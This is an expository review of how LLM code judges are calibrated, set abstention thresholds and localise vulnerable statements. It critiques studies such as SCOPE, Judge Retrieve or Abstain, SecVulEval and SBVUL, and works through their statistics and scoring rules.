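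Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested this idea on 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were to repair 777 bugs and 1,041 vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript, and to revise 900 pieces of code in response to review comments. They compared the average token probability with several alternatives, including the lowest token probability, and applied Platt scaling to each.

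The lowest token probability did best overall. On bug repair, where a fix counted as correct only if it exactly matched the known one, its ECE after scaling was between 0.04 and 0.07, and the calibrated values were spread over five to nine of the ten confidence bins. The values for average token probability fell into a single bin for five of the 14 models, and into no more than three bins for any model.

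Some of that advantage comes from the scale of the numbers. On the review task, the average token probability ranked correct revisions above incorrect ones at least as well as the lowest did, yet it collapsed after Platt scaling for nine models. Lin and colleagues penalised large values of w when fitting their curves, and only a very large w could spread out averages that all lie close to 1. A collapse therefore doesn't always mean the signal is useless. Rescaling the averages before fitting might have prevented some of the collapses.

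Vulnerability repair was much harder to predict. Lin and colleagues also counted a vulnerability repair as correct if it silenced a warning from a static analyser (a program that searches code for known patterns of error without running it) and caused no new warnings. With the lowest token probability as the measure of confidence, the ECE was only 0.03 to 0.07, excluding two models whose confidence collapsed. But comparing the remaining models' Brier scores with their success rates gives skill scores between about −0.05 and 0.05, which is no better than a constant answer within rounding. The same calculation gives 0.06 to 0.32 for bug repair with exact matching. The low ECE for vulnerabilities therefore mostly shows that the models' confidence was close to their average success rate.

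Lin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for groups of similar cases, a method they call local Platt scaling. It helped most on review comments. When any revision that moved the code closer to the reference counted as correct, CodeLlama-7B's ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The review task had more room for improvement, perhaps because its calibration examples came from a different and noisier dataset than its test cases. The gains on bug repair were small. The study reports the grouping settings that gave the best calibration scores, so the gains may be smaller for a team that must choose settings in advance.

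### A model's own code and other people's

In all three studies, the models rated code they had written themselves, but a code judge more often reads code by a person or another model. Generation probabilities do not transfer to such code, because they reflect the model's confidence while writing. A judge can calculate how probable somebody else's code is as text, but that probability does not measure correctness.

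A stated number, or the probability of "True" against "False", is easier to transfer because the model gives it in a separate request after reading the finished code, and an evaluator could send the same request for any program. The calibration may still differ, because a model that misread the task while writing may misread it again while checking its own code. The mix of good and bad code will also differ, and a calibration curve fitted at one success rate can fail badly at another, as it did between line completion and function writing.

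Authorship may matter too. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo flagged correct Java functions as wrong more often when people had written them. If its confidence that such functions were correct was also lower, a calibration curve fitted on model-written code would underestimate the probability that correct human-written code is correct. The study did not record confidence, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened. Researchers could check by collecting a judge's confidence in several authors' solutions to the same tasks, running the same tests on every solution, and plotting a separate reliability curve for each author.

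## Judges that decline and pipelines that drop findings

A team that lets a judge hand doubtful cases to a person has to choose a confidence threshold. If the team picks one because past verdicts above it were rarely wrong, that low error rate may be luck when it comes from only a few dozen cases. Statistical methods can allow for this, but they make the judge abstain more often. Many code-review pipelines also abstain in a way, by removing doubtful findings before anyone sees them.

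### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a model to decline. In deferral, the user compares the model's confidence with a threshold after it has answered, and can change that threshold at any time. In explicit abstention, "I don't know" is one of the answers the model has learned to give. Qwen3-4B's abstentions in CWE-Trace came from the model itself, so the user had no threshold to adjust. Training a model to abstain has the same drawback, and when Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed.

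Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set such thresholds for models that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. With a single threshold, the procedure is:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with known answers, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the verdicts it accepts and the errors among them.
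3. From those two counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound at or below the target.

The upper bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If w of m accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is the error rate u at which w or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. With no errors, the calculation is short:

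(1 − u)^m = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With a threshold fixed in advance, a team needs 59 accepted verdicts without an error to claim an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The upper bound u is 4.95% for 59 error-free verdicts and 5.03% for 58. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but u is 10.2%.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a looser condition for judges that choose the better of two answers. Each correct accepted verdict subtracts the target α from a running total, each wrong one adds 1 − α, and the total must be −1 or lower. This amounts to requiring

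(errors + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ α

For a 5% target, the two conditions require these numbers of accepted verdicts:

| Errors among accepted verdicts | Clopper–Pearson | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 20 |
| 1 | 93 | 40 |
| 2 | 124 | 60 |

SCOPE needs fewer verdicts than Clopper–Pearson because its guarantee is weaker. Clopper–Pearson limits the chance that a calibration set makes a bad threshold look acceptable. SCOPE's theorem bounds only the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, and as stated, even that bound cannot hold for every judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Its 20 most confident calibration verdicts will all be right in about 12% of calibration sets, and SCOPE will then accept a threshold for a 5% target, even though 10% of the verdicts accepted at any threshold will be wrong.

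The condition worked well in SCOPE's experiments, which had 1,000 calibration cases and more informative confidence scores. With a target error rate of 10%, an average of 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. To get the confidence scores, Badshah and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities. If a judge prefers an answer with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which is close to undecided. When Qwen2.5-7B instead stated its confidence as a number, that number had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50 on the three main benchmarks, no better than chance.

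### A second attempt before abstaining

Under a strict target, a judge can end up deciding very few cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* therefore adds a second mode for when the judge's confidence is too low. The system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The judge abstains only if the new verdict fails a second threshold.

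Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half of each for calibration and half for testing. With a 20% error target, Qwen3-8B had the following coverage when it judged answers written by another copy of itself:

| Dataset | Judge alone | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% |
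| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% |

Much of this gain comes from more accurate verdicts rather than better choices about when to abstain. On PopQA, search raised the judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. A judge that is wrong 12% of the time can meet a 20% error target without abstaining.

The search results also explain less of the gain than the study claims. In one control, the judge received the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%, so about three quarters of the gain occurred without any retrieved evidence. The study says that no control without search exceeded 7%, but its own table contradicts this. Asking the judge to check its first verdict had little effect, so the wording of the second prompt seems to matter.

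Stricter targets left little coverage even with search. At a 5% target, the same judge accepted 12% of cases on TriviaQA and none on the other three datasets. Coverage also depended on how the study defined an error. Its "correct" labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers required an exact match instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

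### Why a search for thresholds needs a correction

The 59-verdict calculation assumes that nobody used the calibration results to choose the threshold. A threshold whose true error rate is just above the target still has about a 5% chance of passing. If a team tried 20 such thresholds, each on a separate set of cases, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

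The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and a threshold whose accepted verdicts contain no errors needs 117 of them instead of 59. A system that uses two thresholds has to search over pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, which raises the requirement to 328 accepted verdicts.

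The coverage figures in the table above do not include this correction. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, and report corrected results separately. With the correction, coverage at the 20% target stayed at 100% on PopQA and fell only to 93% on TriviaQA, but it fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They argue that achievable coverage is closer to the uncorrected figures, because the Bonferroni correction ignores the overlap between neighbouring thresholds.

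Without the correction, average error rates stayed at or below the target in every configuration. But the guarantee applies to each calibration, and an average over 100 random splits doesn't show how many splits exceeded the target. A team with enough labelled cases can avoid the problem by using some to choose a threshold and the rest to calculate the bound. It then tests only one threshold on the second set, so the requirement returns to 59.

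### What the guarantee would mean for code

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses only factual questions, so its method is untested on code. SCOPE's main experiments measure agreement with people's preferences between two answers, which is different from finding a fault in one program. The arithmetic applies to any verdict that is right or wrong, but the assumptions are harder to meet for code. A second mode for code could run tests or fetch the functions that call the code under review.

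The main assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The judge discussed earlier had a precision of 94% on balanced code but 25% in a project where 2% of functions are vulnerable. If its calibration set were balanced, a guarantee that at most 10% of flags are wrong would fail in that project, where 75% of them are wrong, even though the judge had not changed. A new programming language, model version or prompt could also break the guarantee.

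Thresholds have also failed to transfer in practice. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) cites measurements by Kotte in which thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed their error target in 14 of 16 transfers to another. But when Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, error rates stayed below the targets even though most of the top-ranked pages had changed.

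A limit on overall error may also be the wrong guarantee when faults are rare. In the project with 2% vulnerable functions, a program that passes everything has an error rate of 2%, so with enough cases it would be certified as below 5%. A security team would do better to limit the miss rate, which is measured only on vulnerable functions. To claim a miss rate below 5%, the judge would have to flag 59 out of 59 vulnerable functions, and finding that many by random sampling would mean checking about 2,950 functions. The labels would also have to be correct, because a guarantee based on faulty labels covers only agreement with those labels.

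The bound also assumes independent cases. Suppose a judge reads 20 functions three times each and makes no error. If it always repeats its first answer, its 60 correct verdicts contain no more information than 20, and the upper bound is 14%, not the 5% that 60 independent verdicts would give.

### Filtering as abstention without a record

A code-review pipeline often generates many candidate findings and then deletes those that a later step doubts. Abstaining on a finding has the same effect on the remaining list, but it normally also sends the code to a reviewer. Deleting the finding leaves the code looking as if the pipeline had passed it.

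Kwon argues that such a pipeline can raise its precision without anyone seeing the cost. The usual report gives

error rate = wrong findings kept / findings kept

Real findings that the filter deleted appear nowhere in this fraction. The error rate falls whenever the filter removes wrong findings at a higher rate than right ones, however many right ones go with them. The judge with 65 flags, 16 of them right, shows how much this can hide. Its project has 20 vulnerable functions, and the filters are hypothetical:

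| Filter | Findings shown | Right | Precision | Real findings deleted | Vulnerable functions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 16 | 25% | 0 | 4 |
| Careful | 32 | 16 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| Harsh | 4 | 2 | 50% | 14 | 18 |

Both filters double the precision, but the harsh one deletes 14 of the 16 real findings. A reader who sees only the remaining findings and their precision can't tell how many real ones each filter removed.

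Counting false alarms can also mislead. Deleting half of the 65 findings at random would remove about 24 false alarms and 8 real findings, halving the number of false alarms without improving precision. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, where withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly without improving any decision.

Developers are aware of the asymmetry. Kwon quotes the filter prompt of a production code-review tool, which includes a warning that a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while removing a correct one loses a finding without anyone knowing. Kwon reports that the tool still keeps no list or count of what it removes.

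A pipeline can keep such a list with little overhead, recording the location of each deleted finding, the step that removed it and the reason. A reviewer can then check a random sample of the deletions. If a sample of 59 contains no real findings, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all deletions were mistakes. Among 10,000 deletions, that could still be almost 500 real findings, so a large pipeline would need a larger sample.

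A record should also distinguish "nothing found" from "nothing reviewed". In a follow-up that Kwon abandoned, the models ran out of quota partway through. The script that tracked progress counted output folders and reported all 24 pairs of runs as complete, but every planned reviewer had produced output in only 2 of them. An empty list from one of the other 22 could have been mistaken for a review that found no problems.

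### Four review arrangements and eight defects

Kwon tested whether a second round of review finds more defects without adding wrong claims. The experiment used eight files, each with a planted defect, and ran each of four review arrangements three times on every file. Three arrangements used the same two models, one reviewing logic and the other security. In the first, the models made one pass. In the second, they made two passes, and each model saw the other's findings before the second pass. The third also had two passes, but with those findings hidden. The fourth arrangement was an external review tool called octo.

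Each arrangement had 24 runs. One pass detected the defect in 14 of them, two passes with shared findings in 18, two passes with hidden findings in 22, and octo in 9. Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent, gives p = 0.017 for the difference between 22 and 14. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two arrangements were equally likely to detect the defect. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 significant.

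But the runs were not independent, because three runs on one file tend to succeed or fail together. Across all arrangements, 21 of the 32 sets of three repeats were either all successes or all failures. Kwon therefore compared the arrangements file by file:

| File | Detections in 3 runs, one pass | Detections in 3 runs, two passes (hidden) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| g02 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| g03 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
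| g04 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h01 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h02 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| h03 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| h04 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| h05 | 1 | 3 | +2 |

Five files differ, all in favour of two passes. If the arrangements were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, which gives 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, produce a total difference as large as 8, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six differences in the same direction would have given 0.031, but extra repeats on the same five files could not have brought the p-value below 0.0625. Kwon made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the smallest p-value to 0.25.

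Even the gap of 8 detections arose mostly before the second pass. In the arrangement with hidden findings, the first pass detected 20, while the one-pass arrangement detected 14 with identical stored prompts. The second pass added 2 detections with hidden findings and 3 with shared findings, where the first pass had detected 15. All five additions were on file g02, and neither second pass lost a detection. The difference of 6 detections between runs with identical prompts was therefore larger than the 2 or 3 that a second pass added.

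The preprint has other weaknesses, most of which Kwon lists. One person built the defects and the scoring rules. Kwon used a keyword search to check whether a review had found the defect, and a local language model to check whether its other claims were true. File h05 had no independent answer key, so Kwon inferred one from the reviews. Without that file, only four files differ and the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Octo returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs, and those runs counted as failures to detect the defect. Kwon also kept only the last successful run for each file and repeat, and runs may not have failed at random.

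Eight files are too few to show that a second pass is useless. By Kwon's calculation, the test would reliably detect only an arrangement that does better on about 80% of files, and detecting a smaller advantage would require 12 to 25 files. The experiment also did not measure how deleting findings affects precision. The only evidence on that is an anecdote from a single run, in which requiring models to agree lowered the error rate and cut the findings from 8 to 6.

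### When reviewers cannot check everything

Abstention helps only if somebody reviews the cases the judge declines. Suppose the judge abstains on the 65 functions it would have flagged, 16 of which are vulnerable, and a reviewer has time to check 20. If the reviewer picks those 20 at random, about 5 will be vulnerable. If unreviewed code is released by default, the other 11 vulnerable functions are released along with the 4 that the judge passed, so three quarters of the project's 20 vulnerable functions are missed.

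Setting a threshold for a target error rate does not account for how many cases people will have to review. With a 10% target on HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B accepted 4% of cases even with web search, which would leave 96% for people. Badshah and colleagues did not include human review in their experiments and set the abstained cases aside. A team with a fixed number of reviewers might lower the threshold until the queue is short enough, but it must then accept the resulting error rate. Chow's rule has a related problem because it assumes a fixed penalty for sending a case to a person. Once the queue is full, each new case displaces another, so the true penalty rises.

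Reviewers also make mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how to decide whether AI agents are ready for use in companies, therefore evaluates the model and the human review path as one system, with a single reliability requirement and a cost. If a judge decides 70% of cases with 5% errors and reviewers decide the rest with 10% errors, the system is wrong 6.5% of the time. Overworked reviewers could raise that figure even if the judge's selective error stayed the same.

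If reviewers can't check everything, the order of the queue matters. The obvious order puts the cases most likely to be wrong first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes time on errors that a reviewer cannot fix, and propose ranking by

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / review cost

The test compared two orders for reviewing answers, one by risk and one by review value. It used 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Under both orders, almost all the answers sent to review were wrong. About 60% of the wrong answers went unreviewed, the minimum possible, since 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 wrong answers. The review-value order selected about 102 errors that could be repaired with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the risk order.

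This result follows partly from the study's design, because the researchers assigned ease of repair by type of error, and the type also largely determined whether an error counted as repairable. No people took part, and none of the data was code. Their ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did. It selected for review nearly all the wrong numbers, which were easy to correct, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. In security review, the same ranking could keep a serious design flaw at the bottom of the queue while reviewers worked through missing length checks.

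## Naming the vulnerable statement: SecVulEval and SBVUL

A reviewer can check flagged functions faster if each flag identifies the vulnerable statement. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 5.5 named a correct statement in 73% of vulnerable functions, but it also reported a vulnerable statement in 54% of functions that developers had already patched. Many earlier evaluations would not have counted those reports because they scored localisation only on vulnerable code.

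### Ranking lines to save reading

*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) used a fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model, to flag vulnerable functions and then rank their lines. The system adds up each token's attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on that token, then sums these totals for each line and ranks the highest-scoring lines first.

They trained and tested it on BigVul, whose labels mark 0.88% of all lines as vulnerable, and reported four measures:

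- Top-10 accuracy, the share of functions with a labelled line among the first ten, was 65%.
- The initial false alarm count, the number of unlabelled lines a reader goes through before the first labelled one, had a median of 1.
- Effort@20%Recall, the share of all the test code that someone must read to find 20% of the labelled lines, was 0.75%.
- Recall@1%LOC, the share of labelled lines that turn up in the first 1% of the code, was 24%.

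The test set had 504,886 lines, so an effort of 0.75% means reading 3,786 of them. If 0.88% of the test lines were labelled, those 3,786 would include about 890 labelled lines. Finding that many by reading in random order would take about 101,000 lines. However, Ding and colleagues found that only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul are labelled correctly, so many of the lines found were probably harmless.

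Top-10 accuracy is also too easy on short functions. About 17% of BigVul's vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking of their lines would succeed.

### What a score on vulnerable functions leaves out

Fu and Tantithamthavorn calculated Top-10 accuracy and the initial false alarm count only for vulnerable functions that the model correctly flagged. The model flagged 86% of the vulnerable functions, so its Top-10 accuracy of 65% means that it put a labelled line in the top ten for about 56% of all vulnerable functions. Both measures also exclude sound functions that the model wrongly flagged, where every line a reader checks is wasted effort.

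Those wasted lines matter most when faults are rare. The judge in the first section's example raised 65 flags, of which 16 were right. If it attached ten lines to each flag and matched LineVul's Top-10 accuracy of 65%, only about 10 of its 65 lists, or 16%, would contain a vulnerable line.

LineVul's two effort measures cover the whole test set, so false alarms count against them. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) also reports Effort@20%Recall, but calculates it only on correctly flagged vulnerable functions, with averages between 2.2% and 6.9%. These averages can't be compared with LineVul's 0.75%. In a typical vulnerable function in BigVul, 7% of the lines are labelled, so even a perfect ranking would have to cover about 1.4% of such code to find a fifth of the labelled lines.

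A ranking always puts some line first, even in sound code. *LineVD* (2022) instead classifies every statement as vulnerable or not, so it can flag none. It found 53% of the vulnerable statements, compared with 14% for an earlier system, IVDetect. Language models that name statements can also return an empty list, so researchers can test them on sound functions.

### SecVulEval

For *SECVULEVAL*, Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2025) collected 25,440 C and C++ functions, 10,998 of them vulnerable, from the records of 5,867 known vulnerabilities. They used only vulnerabilities fixed by a single commit. To exclude unrelated edits, they kept a changed function only if no other function in its file had changed, or if the commit message or vulnerability record mentioned it. They used the statements that the commit deleted or added as labels. They chose statements over lines because C programmers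 often spread one statement over several lines.

They also labelled the outside context needed to recognise each vulnerability, such as a type definition or another function. GPT-4.1 chose this context after seeing the fix and the description of the vulnerability. In a manual check of 100 functions, its choices were right about 83% of the time, excluding four functions for which no context could be identified.

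The tested models worked as a chain of agents. One summarised the function and listed possible dangers, the next requested definitions from elsewhere in the project, and another named the vulnerable statements with reasons. The last agent checked the result and could send it back up to three times.

Ahmed and colleagues scored the answers by hand for 300 functions, 120 of them vulnerable. An answer had to give the correct reasoning and meet one of four conditions:

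- It named exactly the vulnerable statements.
- It named at least one of several places where the commit fixed the same fault.
- It named the vulnerable statements and at most two unrelated ones.
- It named the "sink", the statement where the fault takes effect, with or without the statement that introduced it.

The table gives F1 scores for flagging the function and for naming the statement with the right reason. The last row is calculated for comparison.

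| Model | F1, function | F1, statement and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 22.4% |
| Codestral (22B) | 46.6% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 45.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 35.2% | 13.6% |
| Flagging every function | 57.1% | none named |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best statement-level result, 23.83%, but could hardly tell vulnerable functions from sound ones. It flagged about 75% of the vulnerable functions (90) and 69% of the others (125), or 215 of the 300 in total. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. In one case it reported a possible null pointer four lines after the code had checked that pointer for null.

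Claude flagged 90 vulnerable functions and did not flag another 29. It gave the right statement and reason for 33 of the 90. The published recall of 53.23% matches 33 / (33 + 29). This is too high because it leaves out the 57 functions that Claude flagged for a wrong statement or reason. Ahmed and colleagues write that they count such cases as misses, which would make recall 28%. But their figures suggest that they counted them as false alarms, which lowers precision from 21% to 15%. The same pattern appears for all five models. F1 is unaffected because it weights false alarms and misses equally.

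### How SBVUL finds and checks a statement

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents that share instructions but have separate conversations. The first agent reads a function and searches the surrounding project for the code that calls it and the code it calls. It then lists candidate statements, each with a line number and a reason.

The second agent investigates every candidate and marks it confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. To confirm an unsafe memory copy, for example, it must trace where the copy's size comes from and explain how an attacker could influence that size. SBVUL flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement. Uncertain candidates count as passes in this step, but they stay in the output with an explanation, so a team could still send them to a reviewer.

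The test used 200 of PrimeVul's vulnerable-patched pairs, from 104 projects. Pinzger and colleagues labelled the statements that perform the operation an attacker exploits, whether or not the fix had changed them. Opus 5.5 proposed the labels after seeing the vulnerability description and the fix, neither of which the tested agents saw. Two of the researchers then checked the labels for every function and revised them for six.

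Most of the labels are therefore Opus 5.5's proposals, and Opus 5.5 scored highest. Pinzger and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may favour it. To estimate any advantage, someone would have to label a sample without seeing the proposals.

The other models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two open-weight models, Qwen 3.8 (27B) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the next table, a "hit" is a vulnerable function in which the system found at least one labelled statement. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated over individual statements after the second phase, with vulnerable and patched functions taken together.

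| Model and effort in phase 2 | Hits, phase 1 | Hits, phase 2 | Patched functions with a confirmed statement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, medium | 56% | 26% | 23% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1, high | 73% | 57% | 61% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 69% | 43% | 37% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 77% | 66% | 52% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
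| Opus 5.5, extra high | 77% | 73% | 54% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The first agent proposed about as many candidates in patched functions as in vulnerable ones, so distinguishing the two depended almost entirely on the second agent. For Qwen, the second phase lost more than half of the hits.

Hit rates varied widely with the type of fault. Opus at extra-high effort got hits in 84% of the functions with out-of-bounds memory accesses. But no configuration got more than one hit among the five resource-management faults, such as memory that a program never releases, or among the six assertions that an attacker can trigger. These groups are very small, but the pattern makes sense, since a missing release has no obvious statement to name.

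### False alarms on patched functions

Opus at extra-high effort confirmed 450 statements in the vulnerable functions, and 230 of them were right, for a precision of 0.51. It confirmed another 281 in the patched functions, all of which count as false alarms:

230 / (450 + 281) = 0.31

Leaving out the patched functions would also change the ranking of the models. On vulnerable functions alone, DeepSeek's F1 is 0.42 and Sonnet's is 0.39, but Sonnet is slightly ahead when the patched functions are included.

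Some of the 281 could be real faults that nobody has reported. Pinzger and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens.

More reasoning helped Opus find real faults but did not reduce its false alarms. In the second phase, extra-high effort raised its hits from 131 functions to 146, at 3.5 times the cost, and Opus also confirmed a statement in slightly more patched functions. Qwen got almost the same number of hits with and without reasoning, but reasoning improved its precision. The study ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

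Half of the functions in this test were vulnerable. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if only 3% were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul as a whole, about 2.4% of the statements Opus confirmed would be right. A developer would inspect about 20 flagged functions for each vulnerable one. This estimate assumes that ordinary functions cause false alarms as often as patched ones. It may be too pessimistic, since a patched function still contains most of the code that made the original look dangerous, but the study did not test ordinary functions.

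### From statements to pairs

SBVUL's function verdicts follow from its confirmed statements, so the pair scores from PrimeVul apply to it too. The last two columns of the table below depend on how a second model judged the explanations.

| Model and effort | Correct | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Correct, right statement | Correct, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, medium | 23.5% | 18.0% | 53.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 27.0% |
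| DeepSeek V4.1, high | 29.5% | 54.0% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 21.0% | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 26.0% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 4.5% | 22.0% | 42.5% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 39.0% | 49.5% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 42.0% | 51.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 36.5% | 75.5% |

Opus at extra-high effort has a net score (correct pairs minus reversed ones) of 39.5. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 in the study by Cichoń and Dmitruk, but on different pairs and without SBVUL's tools. Nobody has run Opus 5.5 on SBVUL's pairs with a plain prompt, so we don't know how much the two-agent design adds.

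The comparison with earlier systems has the same problem, because SBVUL's advantage may come more from Opus 5.5 than from the pipeline. Pinzger and colleagues report that SBVUL's 42.0% beats the 33.8% of VulTriage, which gives a model extra information about the code's structure. But VulTriage used the much older GPT-4o, and SBVUL scored below VulTriage with three of its four models. VulTriage's result also covers all 435 PrimeVul pairs, and the gap of 8 points is only about twice its standard error.

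Sonnet 5.5 judged the explanations. It received the labelled line numbers, the reason for each label, and SBVUL's explanations, but not the source code. It accepted 94% to 99% of the explanations that came with a correctly located statement, so requiring an accepted explanation barely lowered the statement scores. DeepSeek V4.1 also judged the explanations from the two Claude models, and the two judges agreed on 96% to 98% of the statements confirmed in vulnerable functions. This makes it unlikely that Sonnet favoured the Claude models, though both judges could make the same mistake where a human rater would catch it.

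The judge's decisions matter much more under the lenient rule, which Pinzger and colleagues took from an earlier evaluation, CORRECT. This rule accepts a good explanation whatever line it points to, and counts a flag on a patched function as a false alarm only if the explanation describes the vulnerability that the patch fixed. Opus's score rises from 42.0% to 75.5% under this rule, with the same answers. The rule does not penalise a system for finding a second, real fault in patched code, but it also does not penalise any invented fault that differs from the old one. A developer would have to investigate those invented faults too, so the stricter score of 42.0% is the better guide to workload.

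### How far the two benchmarks can be compared

SecVulEval's best F1 of 0.24 and SBVUL's 0.41 are calculated differently. SecVulEval scores each function once and tolerates up to two unrelated statements, while SBVUL scores every statement and counts each extra one as a false alarm. SBVUL's function-level F1, which requires a correctly located and explained statement, is a closer counterpart to SecVulEval's score, and Opus reaches 0.64 on it at extra-high effort.

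Even these two figures depend on the share of vulnerable functions, which was 40% in one test and 50% in the other. The underlying rates avoid that problem:

| | Right statement and reason, vulnerable functions | Flagged, other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SecVulEval | 28% | 69% |
| Opus 5.5 (extra high) in SBVUL | 73% | 54% |

The gain in finding the fault is too large to dismiss, but the false-alarm rate is still above 50%. The table can't show what caused the gain, because the models, agents, code and labels all changed. The scoring differed too, since people judged the answers in SecVulEval while a model judged the explanations in SBVUL. Pinzger and colleagues also say SecVulEval's result is based on 1,000 functions, but the May 2025 paper by Ahmed and colleagues gives 300.

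### Which line is at fault?

BigVul and SecVulEval take their labels from fixing commits, on the assumption that the fault is where the developer made the change. But patches changed only 37% of the 380 statements labelled exploitable in SBVUL, and in 113 of the 200 functions they changed none. In 58 cases the patch only inserted code, typically a check before a dangerous operation.

A patch that only adds lines leaves no changed line to label in the old version, and sometimes there is no exploitable statement to label either. Pinzger and colleagues replaced four pairs because the vulnerability was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions, so their scores don't measure performance on faults of this kind.

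Labelling the place of the repair is still defensible. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) chose it deliberately in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* because a defender needs to know which code to change. They score whole files, where the choice probably matters less because a check and the operation it protects are often in the same file. For single statements, SecVulEval's scorers accepted either the changed statement or the sink, which automatic matching does not do.

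Suppose a function contains these lines:

```
10  char buf[64];
11  size_t len = packet_length(pkt);
12  count_packet(pkt);
13  memcpy(buf, pkt->data, len);
14  return parse(buf, len);
```

Line 13 copies "len" bytes into a 64-byte buffer. The sender controls "len", so a long packet overruns the buffer. The fix inserts a length check after line 11. A dataset builder might label line 11 as vulnerable because it is next to the insertion, but under SBVUL's definition the vulnerable statement is line 13.

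The table gives the F1 of five possible answers. The middle column uses a hypothetical tolerance window, which counts a line as correct if it is within one line of the label. In the last two rows, the explanation for line 13 is correct.

| Answer | Exact match to line 11 | Within one line of 11 | SBVUL's rule (line 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, "nothing limits the length" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12, "the packet counter may overflow" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
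| 13, "the copy can overrun the buffer" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 and 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All five lines | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Here an irrelevant complaint about line 12 gets full marks and the correct answer, line 13, gets none, even though the window is meant to allow for near misses. Widening the window to two lines would make line 13 count as correct, but an answer naming all five lines would then score 0.89.

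*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near miss in real data. A CodeBERT detector correctly flagged a BigVul function, but lines 3 and 5 drove its prediction, while the labelled line was 4. Exact matching would reject both lines and a one-line window would accept both, but neither result would show whether the detector had identified the fault.

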